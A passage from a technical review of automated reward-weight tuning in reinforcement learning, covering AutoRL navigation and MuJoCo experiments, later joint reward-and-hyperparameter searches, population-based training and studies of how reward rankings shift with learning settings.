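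The two-wheeled robot gains 62 points for arriving and loses 58 for crashing. The other four terms apply at every step and can easily outweigh these. If distances are in metres, a robot stuck 8 metres from its goal and 0.4 metres from a wall loses 3.04 points per step for goal distance and 0.43 for the step penalty, and gains 0.27 for clearance, a net loss of 3.2. In 18 steps, less than four seconds, it loses about as many points as it would in a crash, so a robot that cannot find a way round an obstacle would score higher under this reward by driving into it.

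Open space creates the opposite incentive. Half a metre from the goal and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, a stationary robot earns 1.34 for clearance and loses 0.19 and 0.43, a net gain of 0.72 per step. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Francis and colleagues report, standing there for a 100-second episode is worth about 132 points, more than twice the reward for arriving. If arrival ends the episode, a robot in a large room earns the most by stopping just short of the goal.

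The trained robot evidently does not often stand still in open spaces, or AutoRL would not have selected it. Offices have few such spaces, and the robot would lose points by standing still within about 0.9 metres of a wall. However, the best reward from this kind of search can rank a useless behaviour above a good one. The search checks only what agents learned on the training floor, and the fault might appear in a building with larger rooms.

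The car's template avoids the problem by rewarding progress instead of closeness and open space, so a stationary car gains nothing and loses 0.10 per step. Progress also makes up nearly all of the reward for a successful trip, since 8 metres of it earn about 16 points and arriving adds 0.82. The sign of the backward term is unclear. Taken literally, a negative weight on a negative quantity would reward reversing, and the search range would rule out a penalty. Presumably backward speed is itself a negative number, which makes the term a penalty.

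Francis and colleagues made this change to the template by hand. After examining which terms had seemed to help the two-wheeled robot, they dropped goal distance, clearance and turning to give the search fewer numbers to tune. They wrote the progress and backward terms to suit the car, which needs room to turn. They also let the car collide up to ten times per episode in training, but still scored it on trips with no collisions.

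### What the comparison with hand-tuning can show

AutoRL's winning agents differ from the hand-tuned ones in reward weights and layer sizes, and for path following, also in waypoint settings. Nobody compared how agents from the end of the reward search and agents from the end of the network search performed in the new buildings, so the 10.4-point gain in path following cannot be divided between reward and network. The forgetting curves suggest that the network contributed some of it.

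The comparison also involved unequal effort. AutoRL picked a winner from up to 1,000 agents in each phase, and neither version reports how many attempts the hand-tuned agent had. Because training runs vary so much, keeping the best of many would improve results even with a fixed, hand-written reward. A fairer baseline would have spent the same 1,000 runs on the hand-tuned settings with different random seeds, and another would have sampled the weights at random. Without these baselines, the study is stronger evidence that AutoRL as a whole produces good navigation agents than that evolving the reward made them good.

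### Trials on a real robot

The team ran both policies, without retraining, on a Fetch, a wheeled research robot about as wide as the simulated one. The Fetch followed an 80.6-metre path three times and drove to a goal 13.4 metres away three times, completing all six runs without a collision. It also passed through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself in all four attempts. In a cluttered room where a person was playing with a dog, it stopped for them and steered round them. The only failures in about 500 metres of driving involved things below the height of the laser, such as feet and the dog's tail.

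These counts are too small to estimate a success rate. After three successes in three runs, a true failure rate as high as 63% is within the usual 95% limit. The trials are better evidence that the policies transfer from simulation at all, which was uncertain for networks trained on a single simulated floor. The real paths stayed close to the simulated ones but had somewhat more turning, perhaps because of the delay between sensing and acting. The trials included only the tuned policies, so they cannot show whether tuning the reward helped with the transfer.

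### Longer journeys with the same kind of policy

An agent trained on trips of about 10 metres is poorly suited to crossing a building. Faust, Ramirez and colleagues addressed this in *PRM-RL* (2017) by combining a learned short-range policy with a probabilistic roadmap, a network of points on a map joined by drivable links. Francis and colleagues replaced that policy, which was trained with a hand-tuned reward, with one trained using AutoRL.

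To build the roadmap, a program scatters points over the floor plan and simulates the policy 20 times between each pair of neighbours. It links two neighbours only if the policy succeeds often enough, at least 90% of the time in the basic version. The map therefore reflects what this policy can do, including going round corners with no line of sight. On a trip, the robot looks up the shortest route and drives from point to point.

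On simulated trips of up to 100 metres in the three test buildings, the AutoRL policy succeeded 8.5% of the time on its own and 91.7% of the time with a dense roadmap. The same kind of roadmap with straight-line links, using the dynamic window approach to drive the robot, succeeded 40.1% of the time. The policy therefore contributes to this success, but the long-range ability comes from the roadmap.

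The comparison with the older system comes closest to isolating the effect of reward tuning. With a sparse roadmap, Francis and colleagues reached 86.5%, against the 49% reported for the hand-tuned policy, and they attribute the gain to the better short-range policy. The gap is surprisingly large, given that AutoRL beat hand-tuning by only 2.5 points on short trips in the journal version. It is more consistent with the first version, in which the hand-tuned agent was much weaker. The 49% also comes from an earlier paper with its own software and training, and the new policy had a tuned network as well as a tuned reward, so the 37.5-point gap is at most an upper estimate of what reward tuning contributed.

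The robot trials were much larger than the first ones, with 176 runs and over 5.8 kilometres of driving.

| Site | Roadmap | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First office | sparse | 27 | 85.2% |
| Second office | sparse | 8 | 37.5% |
| Second office | dense, 100% threshold | 13 | 84.6% |
| Mock living room | sparse | 64 | 85.9% |
| Mock living room | dense, 100% threshold | 64 | 92.2% |

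The robots completed 85.8% of all runs, even though near-collisions triggered an emergency stop and counted as failures. The improvement at the second office came from a better roadmap while the reward stayed the same, though it is based on only 8 and 13 runs. Some faults came from neither the roadmap nor the reward. At one site, curtains behind a glass wall shifted the robot's estimate of its position by half a metre, and it drove dangerously close to the wall for long stretches.

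Francis and colleagues saved the policy every 25,000 steps and kept the best of the 200 versions from each 5-million-step run. If an agent forgets late in training, this procedure still keeps its best earlier policy, so it addresses forgetting with much less computation than a second search of 1,000 agents.

*RL-RRT* (Chiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) used AutoRL policies in a planner that needs no prepared roadmap. The planner grows a tree of possible movements from the robot's current position. To extend the tree, it picks a random point, finds a promising branch and uses the policy to steer from there towards the point. The team reused the policies for the Fetch and the car, and trained a new one for a drifting, thrust-steered craft modelled on the video game *Asteroids*. In simulation, the planner was up to 2.3 times as likely to find a path in a fixed time as a leading planner that uses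 random movements. The team also ran ten plans three times each on a real Fetch, but gave no success rate.

The new craft needed its own reward template, making three templates for three vehicles. Its seven terms include one for speed when an obstacle is within 0.25 metres and one for how far the craft has moved over the last few steps. AutoRL then tuned the weights. Chiang, Hsu and colleagues write that the method produced effective policies "without hand-tuning". This is true of the weights, but it leaves out the work of deciding that a drifting craft should be rewarded for the distance it moves.

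Their most unusual finding was that the critic, which predicts future reward, could not be used to estimate how long the policy would take to reach a point. The planner needs this estimate to choose a branch. Along one of the craft's trajectories, the critic's implied distance to the goal had a large bump in the middle, while the true remaining time fell steadily. The team blamed the proxy reward, because a critic trained on it predicts a mixture of clearance, speed, displacement and penalties, which need not improve as the goal gets nearer. A tuned reward can therefore train a good policy and still be a poor measure of progress towards the goal. The team had to train a separate network on measured travel times. In 74% to 81% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the policy could reach a point.

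## Experiments on the MuJoCo benchmarks

The navigation study left open whether reward tuning would help with other bodies, learning algorithms and objectives. Faust and colleagues tested this in 2019 on four standard tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. They presented the work at the ICML Workshop on Automated Machine Learning. The workshop's call for papers, *AutoML 2019* (2019), limited papers to six pages plus references and offered no archival proceedings. Their paper is therefore short, and it omits several details needed to judge its results.

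### Four bodies and their standard rewards

In each task, the agent moves a simulated body by applying torques to its joints. Gymnasium's *Ant*, a documentation page from the software library that now maintains these tasks, describes a four-legged robot that is 75 cm tall and has eight joints. The body in Gymnasium's *Walker2D* is a torso on two legs with six joints, and it moves in two dimensions, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Gymnasium's *Humanoid* adds arms and a third dimension, and its agent controls 17 torques. These three bodies have to travel forwards, whereas the human figure in Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup* starts on the ground and has to get up and stay up. Faust and colleagues rank the tasks from simplest to most complex as Ant, Walker2D, Standup and Humanoid.

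Each task has a standard reward that experts wrote and weighted by hand. AutoRL kept the terms of this reward and changed only their weights. The table gives the standard weights in the current version of the tasks. The 2019 experiments used an earlier version, which may differ slightly.

| Task | Achievement | Control cost | Impact cost | Survival bonus | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
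| Ant | 1 × forward speed | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1 | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |
| Walker2D | 1 × forward speed | 0.001 | none | 1 | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or torso tilts more than 57° |
| Standup | 1 × torso height, divided by the length of a step | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 1 | never |
| Humanoid | 1.25 × forward speed | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 5 | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m |

The control cost penalises the sum of the squared torques. The impact cost penalises the squared contact forces, up to a limit. Walker2D has three weights to tune, and the other tasks have four.

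Faust and colleagues report new weights between 0 and 1, but they don't say whether these multiply the raw quantities or the terms as the environment already scales them. They almost certainly multiply the scaled terms, because the winning impact weights for the Humanoid are all above 0.3, which would be more than 600,000 times the standard weight if applied to the raw forces. If the weights do multiply the scaled terms, equal weights reproduce the standard reward apart from its overall size.

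### Two learning algorithms

Soft actor-critic (SAC), like DDPG, trains an actor and a critic. Its policy samples actions from a learned distribution, and training maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out, so that the agent keeps exploring. SAC learns repeatedly from stored experience, so it needs relatively little of it. Each SAC agent trained for 2 million steps, equivalent to a little over eight hours of simulated movement for the Humanoid.

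Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a fresh batch of episodes, updates the policy and then discards the batch. One unlucky batch could ruin a good policy, so PPO limits how far each round of updates can move it. In this study, the limit was a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the old one. A batch was 30 episodes for Ant and Walker2D and 240 for the two humanoid tasks. Training took about 19.8 million steps on Ant and Walker2D and 158.4 million on the humanoid tasks, so a PPO agent on the Humanoid trained for 79 times as many steps as a SAC agent.

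### Choosing the true objective

Faust and colleagues ran AutoRL with two kinds of true objective. One was a simple task metric, either distance travelled (Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid) or height reached (Standup). The other was the standard return, the sum over an episode of the standard reward with its original weights.

Neither MuJoCo objective is a yes-or-no measure like the one in the navigation study. A yes-or-no objective worked there because some goals were easy to reach, but standing up has no easy version. If only a full standing height of 1.4 metres counted as success, the agents that levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75 metres would all score zero, and the outer loop would have little to learn from. If one setting in 200 produced an agent that stands, there would be about a 61% chance that the 100 random trials that open the search included no success, leaving the optimiser with 100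 identical scores. With height as the score, it can concentrate on weights similar to those that produced a 0.75-metre agent.

Faust and colleagues describe such metrics as a compromise between a sparse objective and a hand-engineered reward. A designer can specify that higher is better without deciding how to weigh height against effort or impact. Faust and colleagues add that these metrics reach the true objective in the limit, which holds only if the desired behaviour gets the highest score. A metric that measures only distance would not penalise the rolling Humanoid described earlier. The Humanoid can't roll far, however, because the episode ends when its torso drops below one metre. The task's designers wrote that rule, which is independent of the metric and the search.

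When the objective is the standard return, the agent trains on altered weights but is scored with the original ones. An agent that learned perfectly would do best training on the original weights, apart from the effect of discounting. But real agents have limited training and can settle into mediocre habits. Faust and colleagues argue that other weights may lead an agent to good decisions earlier and to more useful exploration. If altered weights raise the standard return, they probably do so by making learning easier, since the definition of success has not changed.

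### Budget and baselines

Four tasks, two algorithms and two objectives gave 16 combinations, each run with the usual budget of up to 1,000 agents and 50 scoring trajectories per agent.

The researchers compared AutoRL with two baselines, both trained on the standard reward.

| Method | Reward weights | Learning hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | standard | default |
| Hyperparameter-tuned | standard | chosen by search |
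| AutoRL | chosen by search | default |

The MuJoCo experiment is better than the navigation study because it includes a hyperparameter-tuned baseline. AutoRL and this baseline both select the best of many trained agents, so AutoRL has no advantage from more attempts.

The hyperparameter search was harder than AutoRL's, though. AutoRL had three or four numbers to choose, while the hyperparameter search had seven for SAC, including the discount factor and three learning rates, and eleven for PPO. A thousand trials spread evenly over four dimensions allow between five and six values for each, compared with fewer than three over seven dimensions and fewer than two over eleven. A search that uses its earlier results does better than an even spread, but it still gets harder as the number of settings grows.

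### Where reward tuning won

Reward tuning beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks with SAC, but only on Walker2D and Humanoid with PPO. This held for both objectives, and both kinds of tuning beat the hand-tuned baseline. The gains over hyperparameter tuning were fairly small on the simpler tasks and large on Humanoid.

The best-known result is for SAC on the Humanoid with distance as the objective, where reward tuning improved on hyperparameter tuning by 489%, so the reward-tuned agent went 5.89 times as far as the hyperparameter-tuned one. The discussion of the results then gives a 64% improvement on the Humanoid without naming the algorithm. This figure is almost certainly for PPO, because the paragraph is about distance and height and the SAC figure comes immediately before it.

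A ratio like 5.89 depends as much on the baseline as on AutoRL. The text gives no distances, and if the baseline falls after a few steps, even a short distance produces a large ratio. The comparison also favours AutoRL because it can adapt the reward to the distance metric, while the baseline has to train on a reward given mainly for staying upright. The gain may therefore come partly from better learning and partly from a reward that fits the metric better.

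The standard-return experiments rule out the second explanation, because in them the baseline is trained on the same return used to score it. Reward tuning still beat the baseline in the same six of eight task-algorithm combinations. Compared with the 489% figure, this is better evidence that reweighting can help an agent learn, though Faust and colleagues show these results only as curves and bars and don't state the size of the gains.

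Faust and colleagues also claim that searching over rewards finds good policies faster. On Humanoid, the reward search produced more high-scoring agents than the hyperparameter search under the same training budget. However, individual agents sometimes learned more slowly. On Ant and Standup with SAC, and on Humanoid with PPO, the AutoRL agent peaked only very late in training. They suspect that the tasks need more training and that the baselines get stuck in local optima. Selection may also contribute, because a search that ranks agents by their final policy favours those that happen to be at their best when training stops.

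### What the agents did

The videos show differences that aren't visible in the scores. Hand-tuned and hyperparameter-tuned PPO agents often fell over, and AutoRL agents trained with SAC travelled fastest.

On Standup, when the search maximised height, no agent stood up fully, and the best SAC agents from both kinds of tuning rose to a steady crouch. When it maximised the standard return, only the AutoRL agent with SAC stood up fully, but it then repeatedly fell down and got up again.

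The loop can score higher than the crouch because the standard reward includes torso height at every step. If a crouching figure holds its torso at 0.75 metres, and a looping figure spends 60% of its time at 1.4 metres and the rest at 0.2, the looping figure averages 0.92 metres. But a figure that stood still at 1.4 metres would score higher than either, and would incur a smaller impact penalty than one that keeps falling. Since the reward is already higher for the right behaviour, the loop looks like a failure of learning rather than a loophole in the reward.

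Faust and colleagues then scored the agents from each search on the other objective. On the Humanoid, agents selected for distance went farthest with both algorithms. On the other tasks, the choice of objective made little difference to the task metric. The researchers report that agents selected on the standard return had the highest standard return in 13 of 16 conditions, but it is unclear what the 16 are, because four tasks and two algorithms give only eight combinations to score on that return. The exceptions appear to be Walker2D and Standup with SAC, and Ant with PPO.

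The researchers conclude that a simple objective can replace a carefully weighted one and so reduce engineering effort. Their results support this for scoring finished agents. But all the agents trained on terms from the standard reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well a designer would do with only a distance metric and no ready-made terms.

### The winning weights

For the Humanoid, the four searches ended with these weights.

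| Reward term | SAC, standard return | SAC, distance | PPO, standard return | PPO, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Control cost | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Impact cost | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Survival bonus | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The ratios between the weights determine which behaviour gets the most reward, and they vary widely. With distance as the objective, the ratio of the impact weight to the speed weight is 0.37 for SAC and 4.3 for PPO. Changing only the objective, from distance to the standard return, lowers PPO's ratio to 0.87. No single weighting emerges as best for the Humanoid, even though the body, the reward terms and the simulator stay the same.

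All four searches reduce the survival bonus relative to speed, to between 3% and 24% of its share in the standard reward. Eleven of the twelve winning settings for Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid give survival a smaller weight than speed. If the weights were random, eleven or more would do so about 0.3% of the time.

A rough calculation that leaves out the cost terms and discounting suggests why. Under the standard reward, a Humanoid that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, while one that walks at 1 metre per second and falls after 500 steps earns 3,125. Under the SAC weights for distance, standing still earns about 300 and the walk that ends in a fall about 720. Walking for the whole episode earns the most under both rewards. But an agent that is still learning to walk will fall often, so the standard reward encourages it to stand still, whereas the tuned reward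 does not.

The new weights also change the overall size of the reward. A Humanoid walking at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 points per step under the standard reward and about 1.4 under the SAC weights for distance, again before costs. This could matter for SAC. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* that the size of the reward affects how much the agent explores, because a larger reward makes the exploration bonus count for less. AutoRL could change the size of the reward and the hyperparameter search could not, which may explain some of AutoRL's advantage with SAC. The SAC agents adjusted the strength of the exploration bonus during training, which should weaken this effect. PPO's default settings rescale rewards automatically, so size should hardly matter there, and reward tuning won less often with PPO. A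 search over a single multiplier for the whole standard reward would have tested this explanation.

Some of the winning weights are probably arbitrary. In Standup, the agent receives a constant survival bonus at every step and the episode never ends early. Every behaviour therefore earns the same total bonus, and changing the bonus's weight cannot change which behaviour is best. The winning values for this weight were 0.86, 0.97, 0.50 and 0.02, and they don't show how much survival matters when standing up.

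### Picking the best of many noisy trials

Because AutoRL keeps the highest of many noisy scores, luck in training can inflate the winner's score considerably. For example, 1,000 equally good settings might produce agents whose distances differ only by luck, following a normal distribution with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The best agent would then travel about 36 metres on average, 81% farther than a typical one, although the search had found no better reward.

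Now suppose that the quality of the weights also varies, with the same standard deviation as luck. The winner will score about 43 metres, but a new agent trained on the winning weights will average only about 31, because half of the winner's lead was luck. Scoring each agent on 50 trajectories measures that agent accurately but does not remove the luck in training, because all 50 trajectories come from the same training run.

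Selecting the best-scoring weights inflates their reported score. Training new agents on those weights with different random seeds would correct for this, but Faust and colleagues do not report doing so. They also don't say how many times they trained the hand-tuned baseline. If they trained it only once or a few times, the comparison between AutoRL and hand-tuning depends a good deal on luck. The comparison with hyperparameter tuning is more reliable because selection inflates both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

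In the sorted Humanoid trials, AutoRL produced more good agents overall than the baseline, which suggests that its advantage did not come from one lucky agent. This could still reflect the ranges that each search covered. A range of learning rates that includes values far too large will produce many failed agents, while every reward in the AutoRL search was a mixture of sensible terms with the right signs. Faust and colleagues list the default hyperparameters but not the ranges they searched.

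Dierkes and colleagues, who later tuned the rewards of Ant and Humanoid in another simulator, Brax, took more precautions. They scored each setting on the average of three training runs, repeated the whole search five times and trained ten new agents on each winning setting. In the table of Humanoid weights, Faust and colleagues report one winning setting per combination, so it is hard to tell whether SAC and PPO need such different impact weights. Repeating the search would help show whether two SAC searches differ just as much.

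### Expertise in the defaults and templates

AutoRL beat the tuned baseline with default learning hyperparameters, which makes the result more impressive, although researchers had been developing SAC and PPO on tasks like these for years and the defaults reflect what worked. Dierkes and colleagues note that reinforcement learning research in general mostly uses familiar benchmarks where good settings are already known. They argue that tuning the reward alone depends on starting with good hyperparameters, which may not be known for a new task.

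The reward templates contain even more prior work. Experts had already decided to reward a walking body for speed and survival and penalise it for effort and impact. They had also put the terms on workable scales, which is easy to overlook because the tuned weights all lie between 0 and 1. The standard weight on the Humanoid's contact forces is 0.0000005. If AutoRL drew this weight uniformly between 0 and 1, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of drawing any value below 0.000001 in 1,000 trials. A search across many orders of magnitude could find it more easily, but someone would first have to realise that this term needs such a range.

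## Later experiments on reward weights, learning settings and human designers

Faust and colleagues compared a search over reward weights with a search over learning hyperparameters. A new task requires choosing both, and the best choice of one may depend on the other. In 2024, Dierkes and colleagues tuned the two separately and together.

### Tuning both at once

The experiments used four tasks. In LunarLander, a probe must land on a platform as quickly as possible. Ant and Humanoid, in the Brax simulator, must travel as far as possible. In Wipe, a simulated robot arm cleans dirt off a table with a sponge. Each task has a hand-written reward with three to seven weights to tune. According to the paper's appendix, the search also covered seven learning hyperparameters for PPO and four for SAC (the main text swaps the two numbers).

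The optimiser was DEHB, which combines differential evolution with a scheme for stopping bad trials early. Differential evolution makes a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. For example, starting from weights of (0.4, 0.3) and adding half the difference between (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.5, 0.1). The algorithm then mixes these weights with those of an existing candidate and keeps the result if it scores better. As the candidates gather in a good region, the differences between them shrink, so the steps get smaller.

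HyperBand, the early-stopping scheme, trains many settings briefly and gives longer training only to the promising ones. Dierkes and colleagues used three lengths: a ninth, a third and all of the normal training. For example, 27 settings might train for a ninth of the normal length, the best nine for a third and the best three for all of it. Each stage then takes as much training as three full runs, so the total is nine full runs instead of 27. The method relies on early scores predicting late ones. Some of the 2019 AutoRL agents peaked only near the end of training, so a short trial might have discarded their rewards.

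Each search had a budget of 133 full training runs for PPO or 80 for SAC, well below the 1,000 in the Google studies. A Humanoid search took about 36 hours with PPO and 60 with SAC, using six graphics processors on average.

The team ran the search five times and trained ten new agents for each winner. To limit the effect of luck, it reported only the new agents' results. A lucky run could still win a search, but its score wasn't included in those results.

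### How the best weight depends on the hyperparameters

The team first mapped how individual reward weights and hyperparameters interact, using PPO on LunarLander. For each pair, they tried every combination of 100 weight values and 100 hyperparameter values, training ten agents per combination. Each map takes 100,000 training runs, which is practical only for a small task.

The best weight for distance to the platform depended strongly on the hyperparameters. The region where training succeeded had sharp edges in places and was not convex, so a setting halfway between two good ones could fail. The best velocity weight depended less on the hyperparameters. The best tilting weight hardly depended on them and was near zero, so this hand-written term contributed little to training.

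A designer who tunes the distance weight at the default discount factor, and then tunes the discount factor with that weight fixed, may therefore miss a better pair. The maps show only part of the problem, because each varies only two numbers and holds the rest at their defaults. The best settings from the joint searches often lay outside the good regions on these maps, probably because the other numbers had changed too.

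### Reward tuning against hyperparameter tuning

The table shows the median result of each kind of search. Lower scores are better on LunarLander. The highest possible score on Wipe is 142.

| Task | Algorithm | Baseline | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Hyperparameters, with random weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 262 | 234 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 171 | 177 |
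| Ant | PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,013 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,112 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 5,913 | 6,033 |
| Wipe | SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 134 | 136 |

Tuning the reward weights and hyperparameters together did best where there was most room for improvement. On the Humanoid with SAC, it beat tuning the weights alone by 14% and tuning the hyperparameters alone by 24%. On Ant, which was already mostly solved, the joint search with PPO did slightly but significantly worse than hyperparameter tuning alone. Despite its larger search space, the joint search matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of its budget in nearly all the SAC experiments.

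These results weaken the 2019 claim that reward tuning is the better use of a budget. In 2019, reward tuning beat hyperparameter tuning in six of eight combinations of task and algorithm. In the later study it did so in two of seven, LunarLander and Humanoid with SAC. The seventh combination, Ant with SAC, gave 7,927 for weights and 8,282 for hyperparameters. On the Humanoid, reward tuning's lead shrank from 489% to 8% with SAC, and with PPO it went from 64% ahead to 7.5% behind.

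The two studies differ in their simulators, reward terms and baselines, so the second does not show that the first was wrong. One likely reason for the change is that the hyperparameter search was easier in the second study, with four settings for SAC instead of seven, and seven for PPO instead of eleven. The new training runs also removed the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many noisy trials. Dierkes and colleagues found no pattern for predicting whether the reward or the hyperparameters need more tuning, which is a good reason to tune both.

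The study also helps answer whether reward tuning in the MuJoCo experiments helped SAC merely by changing the overall size of the reward. The SAC baselines for Ant and Humanoid already had a tuned reward size, so the Humanoid's improvement from 3,273 to 5,284 probably came mostly from the ratios between the weights. Searching for the size separately is still worthwhile. On Ant, the joint search reached 8,199 when the team rescaled the weights to a fixed total and searched for a separate multiplier, compared with 7,625 when they let the weights range more widely.

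The best Humanoid settings for the two algorithms had similar weights:

| Reward term | Standard | Best with PPO | Best with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.25 | 9.28 | 7.61 |
| Survival | 5 | 2.82 | 2.99 |
| Force on the joints | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Survival has four times the weight of distance in the standard reward, but less than half the weight of distance in the tuned rewards. The 2019 searches also reduced the survival bonus, using a different simulator and optimiser, so the standard weights are probably poor for anyone who cares mainly about distance.

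On Wipe, the hand-written standard reward can rank a worse agent above a better one. It includes points for contact with the table, so an arm that leaves some dirt and keeps the sponge down until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes the job quickly. The jointly tuned agents wiped more than those with tuned hyperparameters alone (136 against 132), but their return on the standard reward was lower (127 against 134).

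The choice of outer score can also make an agent more reliable. In a second set of searches, the team used an agent's average score minus its standard deviation across episodes as the outer score. For the joint search with PPO on the Humanoid, this reduced the variation from 7% of the average to 1%, while the distance rose slightly, from 5,433 to 5,485.

All of this depends on a trustworthy outer score. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies the same family of methods as Google's Gaussian process bandit to the weights on individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. A reward model, itself a proxy, provides the score that guides the search. A search of this kind can select weights that exploit the reward model's errors, a risk that a direct measure such as distance largely avoids.

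### What evolution adds to the search

In one arm of the study, DEHB chose the hyperparameters but the reward weights were random. Of these experiments, this arm comes closest to testing evolutionary search itself, and the results are mixed.

On the Humanoid with SAC, the standard weights with tuned hyperparameters reached 4,881, random weights 5,913 and evolved weights 6,033. Trying random weights therefore improved the result by 21%, and evolving them added another 2%, which was not a detectable difference (p = 0.99). With PPO on the same task, random weights added about 6% and evolution about another 6%, and the gain from evolution was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Evolution made the most difference for PPO on LunarLander, where landings were 12% slower with random weights than with evolved ones. In the other four combinations of algorithm and task, the two methods were within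 4% of each other, and random weights were slightly ahead on LunarLander with SAC.

So a good part of the benefit, at least on some tasks, comes from trying many sensible weightings and keeping one that works. The random arm included selection, because DEHB kept combinations of weights and hyperparameters that scored well and dropped the rest. It also used tuned hyperparameters throughout. Dierkes and colleagues did not run a direct test of AutoRL, which would compare random and evolved weights under default hyperparameters.

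The reward designers also helped random search, because their standard weights set the search ranges. Each positive weight could vary from 0 to the first power of ten above its standard value, or to 1 if that power was smaller. The Humanoid's distance weight of 1.25 and survival weight of 5 could vary from 0 to 10, and its force weight of 0.1 from 0 to 1. Dierkes and colleagues argue that practitioners usually know roughly how important each term is but not the exact ratios. This is reasonable, but it gives random search a good start. A random force weight is on average five times the standard value. If all three ranges had run from 0 to 10, it would have been 50 times the standard value, and many more trials would probably have produced a Humanoid that barely moved. On a new task with no standard weights, someone has to guess these magnitudes, and a method that learns from bad trials should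 have a larger advantage over random choice.

### Changing the weights during training

AutoRL and DEHB keep the reward weights constant while an agent trains, whereas population-based training changes them during training. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind used this method to train agents for Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

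The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each of 30 agents had its own rule for converting these points into rewards, and the agents trained by playing with and against one another. The method periodically replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' reward rules and learning hyperparameters. The inner loop maximised each agent's own reward, while the outer loop selected for the probability of winning. AutoRL has the same two loops, but here both run at once in a single population, without hundreds of separate training runs.

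Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Agents with a hand-tuned reward levelled off below strong human players, while the evolved agents surpassed those players by a wide margin. After twelve hours of practice against a fixed pair of evolved agents, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games. The evolved agents also had a new kind of network with memory and two timescales, and they trained in a varied population, so the gap between them and the hand-tuned agents doesn't measure the value of evolving the reward.

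This method is more useful for producing a strong agent than for finding a reusable reward. The reward weights change during training, so the agent's network has learned under a series of them, and a new agent trained only on the final weights might learn badly. The search also works from the events that the game's designers chose to score.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a reusable schedule instead. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. He added three terms to the reward for success. These rewarded an agent for having any effect, for reaching unfamiliar situations and for being near the goal. Each term's weight followed a line through five points during training, so a schedule had 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules, starting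 with 12 candidates and running for 15 generations. He trained one agent from scratch on each candidate, always with the same random seed. He then trained agents on each winning schedule with ten seeds, including the original one.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Schedule from CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Schedule from xNES, a related evolution strategy | 0.672 | 0.755 |
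| Schedule from differential evolution | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Schedule from L-SHADE, a variant of differential evolution | 0.744 | 0.266 |

The two scores of 0.266 show why it is risky to judge a reward by one training run. The search used only one seed. When agents were trained on these schedules with ten seeds, they scored zero on seven and averaged about 0.89 on the other three, as good as the best rewards in the column.

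The successes are less certain than the failures. The largest gain on DoorKey, 0.076, is about one and a half times its standard error, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did no significance tests. On KeyCorridor, he describes the schedules from CMA-ES and xNES as identical, yet their scores differ by 0.147, nearly five times the gap between CMA-ES and the success-only reward. The two schedules may differ in overall size, since he compared them after rescaling. If they don't, the difference in scores is noise, and the gain over the success-only reward may be noise too.

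He suggests that evolution strategies suit easy tasks and differential evolution suits hard ones. But on KeyCorridor, no search improved on the best candidate in its first generation. The algorithms differed there only in how they drew their first candidates, so the results are weak evidence of how well each algorithm evolves candidates.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Dierkes and colleagues found that the best weight can change with the hyperparameters. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, had already tested how much whole rankings of rewards change, using a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it cannot eat while thirsty. A reward again consists of four numbers,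 for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The team chose each number from nine values and removed rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards.

They first used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. They trained ten agents on each reward, then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.12 between discount factors and 0.11 between learning rates. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

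One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained with it spent between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. Part of the reason may be that an endless run of −1 adds up to −100 at 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, so a learner whose estimates start near zero needs many more updates at 0.99 before those estimates settle.

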